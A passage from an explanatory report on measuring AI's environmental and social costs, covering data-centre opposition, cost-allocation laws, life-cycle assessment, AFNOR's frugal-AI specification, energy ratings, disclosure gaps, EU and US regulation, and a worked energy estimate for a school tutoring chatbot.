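| Data centres are mostly bad for | January | August | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
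| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax income for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Only 4% of people surveyed thought that data centres were mostly good for the environment, for home energy costs or for quality of life nearby. A Gallup poll found that 71% opposed a data centre in their area, a larger share than has ever opposed a nuclear plant, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Yet Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that a majority of Americans say they use AI at least once a day. These views are consistent because a chatbot works equally well from a data centre in another state, so its users have little reason to accept one next door.

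In 2025, opposition helped block or stall 48 American data centre projects worth $156 billion, by Yau and colleagues' count. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres in the November 2026 elections. A local ban protects the people who vote for it, but the developer may move to a place with less power to refuse.

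### Laws that make data centres pay

Some states have tried to protect households without banning data centres. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 puts data centres that use more than 20 megawatts in a separate class of customer, with contracts of at least ten years, so that they pay for the equipment they need. Ohio regulators decided the same year that large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The utility's queue of proposed projects then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher bills, but the pledge is harder to enforce than a contract.

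In the example of the utility with $600 million of fixed costs, if a data centre failed to open, a rule like Ohio's would reduce the resulting price from 14 cents per kWh to 12.7. Households would still pay more than before, and power plants last much longer than the 12 years the rule covers.

These rules also deal mainly with the cost of lines and connections. In the Texas model, household costs would rise by about 1.1 cents per kWh even if data centres paid for every new line, because wholesale prices would still go up. To prevent that, data centres would have to use less power when demand is high or bring new supply. If that supply burns gas, as at Southaven, lower bills could come with harmful air pollution for the plant's neighbours, depending on the air permit and whether anyone enforces it.

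## What a sustainability framework for AI needs to count

An official who looked only at household electricity bills might call the gas plant at Southaven a success, while one who looked only at air quality would call it a failure. Research on AI's effects is similarly divided. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 1,291 studies and found that the 523 on the environment were largely separate from the 768 on human well-being.

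In the environmental sample, 72% of the studies focus on energy use and CO2 emissions, and fewer than 5% address water. Most examine a particular application, such as a smart electricity grid, and only 11% look at system-wide effects such as rebound. The well-being studies cover a wider range of subjects but contain less data. Of these, 54% are conceptual, meaning that the researchers reason about what AI might do without measuring it. Only about 1% consider the people who label training data, mine the metals or live beside the infrastructure.

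Of the environmental studies, 82% present AI's effects as positive, but that share mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. It is a count of papers and doesn't measure how much CO2 AI saves or adds. Engineers who publish on a smart grid have usually built it to save energy, and 92% of the studies of applications are positive, compared with 53% of the studies of system-wide effects. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that tested whether AI strengthens high-emission industries, though their main search ended with 2024, before the Alpines published their work on fossil fuels.

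### A framework with six parts

Luna Carmeno and colleagues propose a framework that covers both environmental impact and well-being. They take the computing, application and system-wide levels that Kaack's team devised for greenhouse gases, extend them to water, materials, land, biodiversity and other pollution, and then apply them to well-being. Most of the examples in the table come from Carmeno's team.

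| Level | Environment | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | electricity, water, mining and discarded hardware | low-paid data work, burdens on communities near mines and data centres |
| Application, such as farming | water, energy and pesticide use | farmers' livelihoods and food security |
| System-wide | rebound, more consumption through targeted advertising | concentration of power, wider inequality |

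The framework makes it harder to mistake the benefits of one application for the effect of AI as a whole. It also shows trade-offs between the parts. AI may help a factory waste less material while putting its workers out of a job, or give people free time that they spend consuming more. Different parts need different policies. Labour standards can protect data workers, clinical trials can test a medical system, and a cap on emissions can limit the growth of the whole industry.

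But the framework has no units or weights. A company could write a sentence in each of the six boxes without measuring anything, so the framework needs tools that produce numbers.

### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment is the most general tool, and it follows the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. Fernandez and colleagues describe its four stages. The analyst chooses a functional unit and a system boundary, lists the resources and waste that cross the boundary, estimates their impacts, such as warming or illness, and checks which steps contribute most and how good the data are.

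The choice of boundary can change a result several-fold. By Léobet and colleagues' figures for the Jean Zay supercomputer, making the H100 chips emits about 2 grams of CO2e for each hour a chip works. Adding the rest of the servers, the storage, the power supply and the cooling system brings this to about 15 grams. These figures assume the computers last ten years, including four in lighter use after they leave intensive service. If they lasted only five years, the total would be about 22 grams.

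The ISO standards require analysts to state such choices but leave the choices to them. A life-cycle assessment also takes the service as given. It can show which of two systems produces a thousand summaries with less harm, but not whether anyone needed them.

### France's specification for frugal AI

AFNOR, the French standards body, addressed need in SPEC 2314, published in 2024. More than a hundred people from business, government, research and campaign groups worked on it, according to Greentech Innovation's *Digital ecological footprint*. SPEC 2314 is a working group's agreement, not a French standard.

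AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an English summary, sets three conditions for calling a service frugal. The provider must have shown that the task needs AI and that no less energy-intensive solution would meet the same objective. Everyone involved must follow good practice, and the uses must aim to stay within planetary boundaries. The full text, AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, distinguishes frugality from efficiency. Efficiency means producing a fixed result with fewer resources, while frugality means accepting a result that is good enough. For example, a museum could make its translation system more efficient by buying better chips, or more frugal by translating only the pages that foreign visitors read.

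The specification measures an AI system's impact over a year with a simple formula:

annual impact = a × x + b + c × y

Here a is the impact of one request, x is the number of requests, b is the fixed impact, including that of training, c is the impact of retraining the model once, and y is the number of retrainings. Failed training runs count. An account of a whole service must also include web servers, networks and users' devices. For electricity, AFNOR prefers location-based carbon figures to market-based ones.

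The treatment of indirect effects is much weaker. Providers have to list possible rebound effects and state how well any planned countermeasure should work, but they don't have to estimate the size of the effects. The working group also left out social and ethical issues and took no position on how useful AI is in fields such as health. Its test can therefore be used to reject a language model where a simple form would do, but not to decide whether a clinic or an advertising agency has the better claim to the electricity. The group had no measurements for ranking its 31 recommended practices, so it relied on experts' votes.

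### The AI Energy Score and the Green Software Foundation's measure

Most buyers will never carry out a full life-cycle assessment, but they can check a model's AI Energy Score. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced the score as a standard way to compare models on the same task. Each model gets one to five stars based on the energy that the graphics chips use for 1,000 queries.

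Energy use differs greatly between models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 7B used 19 Wh to generate text for 1,000 queries, while Command-R Plus used 3,426 Wh, about 180 times as much. Fortune (2025) reports that in a later round of tests, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. That is close to the 25-fold difference the Michigan group measured between problem solving and ordinary conversation.

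Garland and Heneghan point out that under a rating based only on energy, a weaker model, or one that writes shorter answers, can look more efficient because it performs less useful computation. The rating should therefore appear beside a measure of quality on the same task. The rating also leaves out training, water and the manufacture of hardware, and outsiders can't run the test on a commercial model without the company's help.

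The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, measures carbon instead. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* expresses emissions as a rate for each functional unit:

carbon score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ number of functional units

The group has since extended the method to AI, and the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?* lists Google, IBM and Microsoft among more than 20 organisations that took part. According to the foundation, the extension has a provider score, which covers development, training and deployment, and a consumer score, which covers inference and monitoring. Developers and users each get a figure they can act on, but a buyer who reads only the consumer score will miss the emissions from training.

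A functional unit can contain several calls to a model. In a worked example from the Green Software Foundation, one user request sets off three calls, to a planner, a collector and a writer. Counting the three calls as one request prevents a developer from lowering the score by splitting a job into smaller calls.

| Tool | What it measures | Asks whether AI is needed | Rebound and other indirect effects | Benefit to people |
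|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO life-cycle assessment | any environmental impacts the analyst includes | no | only if the analyst includes them | no |
| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | climate, minerals and energy first, then water and air pollution | yes | described in words | no |
| AI Energy Score | chip energy for 1,000 queries | no | no | no |
| Green Software Foundation's measure | carbon over the life cycle | no | no | no |

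All four measure resources far better than they measure what people gain, and all depend on data that model developers mostly keep private.

### How much companies disclose

Luccioni and colleagues examined environmental disclosure for the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens these 20 models processed went through models with no environmental disclosure. Another 14% went through models whose developers had released enough information for outsiders to estimate their environmental impact. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the only model with direct environmental figures, handled the remaining 2%.

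These percentages don't cover ChatGPT's own app or Google's, and they predate the figures that Google and Mistral published that summer. But the wider record is also poor. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable AI models, and then fell sharply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water used in their final training runs.

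Without official numbers, people repeat whatever figures they can find. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Alex de Vries used this remark to estimate that a prompt takes 3 Wh, and others compared that with the 0.3 Wh per search that Google had reported in 2009. Hennessy was talking about cost, not energy, and had no connection with OpenAI. Luccioni and colleagues found the 3 Wh figure, or the claim that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a search, in 53 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use.

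Unsupported figures can also make the industry look better. The claim that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% goes back to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and didn't publish a calculation for the whole world.

### Reasons for secrecy and the case for labels

Companies usually say that disclosure would help their competitors. The concern has some basis, because a rival who knew the energy per request could better estimate the model's size and running costs. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies list ingredients and health care providers disclose side effects and prices, and both industries still compete. Publishing the average energy use for each type of task wouldn't reveal a model's design, just as an ingredient list doesn't reveal the recipe. Google has also published an energy figure per prompt without obvious harm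 to its business, though it gave the median rather than the average.

Fernandez and colleagues add that when a company withholds data, analysts can make estimates from averages and secondary sources. These estimates often span a wide range, as with Grok 4's training.

Providers' secrecy leaves customers without the data they need for their own environmental reports. Garland and Heneghan note that Google's carbon-reporting tool for cloud customers covers Gemini at the account level, while Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office programs leaves out Copilot. The missing emissions are still small. In their model, AI makes up around 0.1% of the indirect emissions that Australian universities report today, rising to about 1% at a typical university in the 2030 scenario.

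Public energy labels might change which models people choose. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that for some tasks, the energy used by open models varies by a factor of 300. Energy Star, the American label for appliances, has saved an estimated 5 trillion kWh, according to Fernandez and colleagues. A label on a chatbot would probably do less, because the user doesn't pay the electricity bill and the smaller model often gives worse answers. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) identifies this trade-off between energy and quality as the main difficulty for people choosing between models. Labels may work better on large buyers, who can test whether the smaller model is good enough and then choose it for thousands of people.

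### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give the documents to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish them. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

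Developers of open models are exempt from reporting unless the model poses a systemic risk. Lucie 7B is an open model whose developers probably didn't have to report anything, yet its training run has one of the most complete public accounts.

The largest gap is in the coverage of inference, the stage when a model answers people. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls the Act's weak coverage of this stage a loophole, since it often takes much of a system's energy. On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report training energy in megawatt-hours, but for inference they report only a benchmark of the computation. *VERA* (2026), which describes a dashboard for testing models against the Act, adds that an organisation using someone else's model may have no way to observe these figures itself.

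Other parts of the Act call for technical standards on resource use and encourage voluntary environmental codes. iTeh Standards' *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* summarises a technical report that European standards bodies have prepared on measuring AI's impact. The report gives guidance but doesn't create duties.

A separate EU scheme requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, renewable electricity and reused heat every year. The EU publishes the results as national and European totals, which don't separate AI from other computing. Even an official with access to both the model reports and the data centre reports would struggle to calculate the water used for a prompt, because neither set shows which models run in which data centres.

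No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to publish how much energy or water their models use. A 2024 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, proposed measurement standards and voluntary reporting, but Congress didn't pass it. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its climate rules in 2024, before they took effect, and stopped defending them in court in 2025, though Luccioni and colleagues list them among existing disclosure laws. California's climate disclosure law requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report emissions from 2026, but only as a company-wide total, which doesn't show how much of Google's or Microsoft's emissions came from a chatbot.

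### Nine entries for a fair account

A fair comparison of costs and benefits needs nine entries. Some come from existing tools, and the rest come from evidence on the benefits and on who bears the costs.

First, the functional unit should be a finished service. Suppose one model uses 0.2 Wh per attempt and needs six attempts to write a working program, while another uses 1 Wh and succeeds the first time. The first model uses one-fifth as much energy per attempt but 20% more per working program.

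The system boundary determines which machines an estimate includes. Léobet and colleagues cite official figures in which users' devices account for 79% of the emissions from digital technology in France in 2020, data centres for 16% and networks for 5%. AI has probably raised the data centres' share since then. Still, an estimate that covers only the data centre can miss a large part of a service's footprint, and it can't be meaningfully compared with one that includes devices.

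Leaving out training energy misleads most when few people use a model. If a ministry trained a model like Lucie and citizens sent it only 10 million requests, training would add 52 Wh to each request, about 150 times the energy of a short answer.

Averages also hide local conditions. Jean Zay evaporates only 0.07 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, in an area without water stress, and supplies enough waste heat to heat about 1,500 new homes. A French or European average would reflect neither fact. It could just as easily hide a data centre elsewhere that draws on a shrinking aquifer.

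A service's estimated saving depends on the alternative it is compared with, so a provider can inflate the saving by choosing a bad alternative. AFNOR requires the alternative to be credible. For a driver-assistance system, for example, the provider must use as the baseline an average car at the time of launch, which already has some such aids, rather than a car from the 1980s.

If a framework counts only energy use and environmental harm, the best AI system will always be one that nobody uses. Adding the benefits as a single total of hours or dollars fixes this, but gives an hour saved on advertising copy the same weight as an hour saved on a disability claim. Recording the benefits separately for each need lets people who disagree about priorities apply their own weights.

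A sustainability framework should count how benefits and harms are distributed, because a good average can hide losses. If a service raises half its users' test scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by two, the average gain is four points, but the users who lost may be the ones who most needed help. The framework should also count the effects on people who never use the service, including those who live near its data centres and the workers who labelled its data.

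Rebound matters most when the account uses rates. A company that halves the carbon per request and then handles three times as many requests gets a better score under the Green Software Foundation's method, but its emissions rise by 50%. The account therefore needs to include total emissions as well as the rate, measured again after people have had time to change their habits.

The last entry is uncertainty. If one system uses 1 to 3 Wh per task and another uses 2 to 4 Wh, a table that shows only the midpoints will make the first look more efficient, which the data can't support. Blank entries also need care, because readers and spreadsheets tend to treat them as zero.

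### A tutoring chatbot for 20,000 pupils

Suppose a school system wants to give 20,000 pupils a chatbot for maths practice. Each pupil uses it for half an hour twice a week, 36 weeks a year, and sends 20 messages per session. That makes 1,440 messages a year per pupil and 28.8 million in total.

Each message sets off two model calls, one to write a hint and one to check the mathematics. Garland and Heneghan estimate an average of 0.26 Wh for general chat and 1.6 Wh for reasoning, so a message takes about 1.9 Wh if the hint uses general chat and the check uses reasoning. Over a year this comes to 2.7 kWh per pupil, or 54 MWh for the whole system. The yearly figure per pupil would be 0.4 kWh without the check and 4.6 kWh if both calls needed reasoning.

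OpenAI's rough split between research and inference in 2025 suggests doubling the inference figure to account for training. The table gives the nine entries for one pupil over one year.

| Entry | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | 36 hours of maths practice | a unit based on what the pupil learns |
| System boundary | 2.7 kWh for answers, 2.7 kWh for a 75-watt laptop | networks |
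| Training share | 2.7 kWh | the provider's own figure |
| Local conditions | 2.1 kg of CO2e in the United States, 0.2 kg in France or 3.6 kg in India; 11 to 59 litres of water | the data centre's location and water supply |
| Counterfactual | none | what pupils would do without the chatbot |
| Benefit by need | education, amount unknown | results of an exam taken without help |
| Distribution | none | results by income, language and disability |
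| Rebound | 2.7 kWh more for answers if use doubles | records of use after the first year |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 to 4.6 kWh for answers | whether the chatbot helps at all |

The carbon and water figures cover training the model and generating answers. They use the grid averages that Garland and Heneghan list and the range of water rates for power generation. Manufacturing the data centre's equipment would add only about 0.1 kg of CO2e at Jean Zay's rate.

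The laptop may account for more emissions than the model. Making a laptop emits roughly 250 kg of CO2e. If pupils use each one for 4,000 hours over its life, 36 hours of practice accounts for 2.3 kg of that, and the electricity for those hours adds 1 kg on the American grid. The total of 3.3 kg exceeds the model's 2.1 kg. But if the pupils would have done the same exercises on the same laptops anyway, the chatbot causes none of the 3.3 kg.

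The choice of counterfactual could also make the chatbot appear to cut emissions. A private tutor who drove 10 km to see one pupil every week would emit about 72 kg a year, more than 30 times as much as the model. But very few school systems send a tutor to every pupil's home, so this comparison would fail AFNOR's test of a credible alternative. The realistic alternatives are a textbook, ordinary practice software with hints that teachers wrote in advance, or more time with a teacher.

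AFNOR's question about whether a task needs AI also applies most obviously to practice software. Much of school maths consists of familiar exercises with predictable mistakes, which prewritten hints can handle. A language model is more useful when a pupil explains a wrong idea in their own words. The schools could use prewritten hints for the predictable mistakes and call the model only for these explanations, which might remove most of the 28.8 million messages.

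The benefit is the hardest entry to fill in. In the American trial, where a model advised human tutors, 4 percentage points more pupils mastered a topic. If the chatbot achieved the same, 800 more of the 20,000 pupils would master it, and answers and training would use about 134 kWh for each of those 800. An extra pupil mastering the topic is a far more useful functional unit than a prompt, but the 4 points come from a different kind of service. The Turkish trial is a closer match, and its hint-giving chatbot made no difference to later exam scores, while its ordinary chatbot lowered them. If no extra pupils master the topic, the energy per success has no meaningful value.

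The school system could fill several gaps with a single trial. It could randomly assign some schools to the chatbot, some to ordinary practice software and some to their usual teaching, then have every pupil take an exam without help at the end of the year. Comparing the groups would show what pupils would have learned without the chatbot and how much it helped, and breaking the results down by income and language would show which pupils benefited. Usage records from the following year would show whether pupils had started sending more messages or using the chatbot for other homework.

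The schools have to get other figures from the provider, ideally before signing the contract. Following Garland and Heneghan's recommendations, they should request the mean energy per call, the number of calls made for each message, and the location of the data centres. If the schools ran an open model on their own server, they could measure its electricity use themselves, but a server that sat idle every night and all summer might use more energy per answer.

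The trial should come before any effort to refine the energy estimate. At 10 cents of external damage per kilowatt-hour, the electricity used for answers and training causes about 54 cents of damage per pupil each year, or 92 cents at the high end. A chatbot that reliably helped pupils learn would be worth far more than that, while one that left them less able to do maths on their own would be a bad choice even if it used no electricity.
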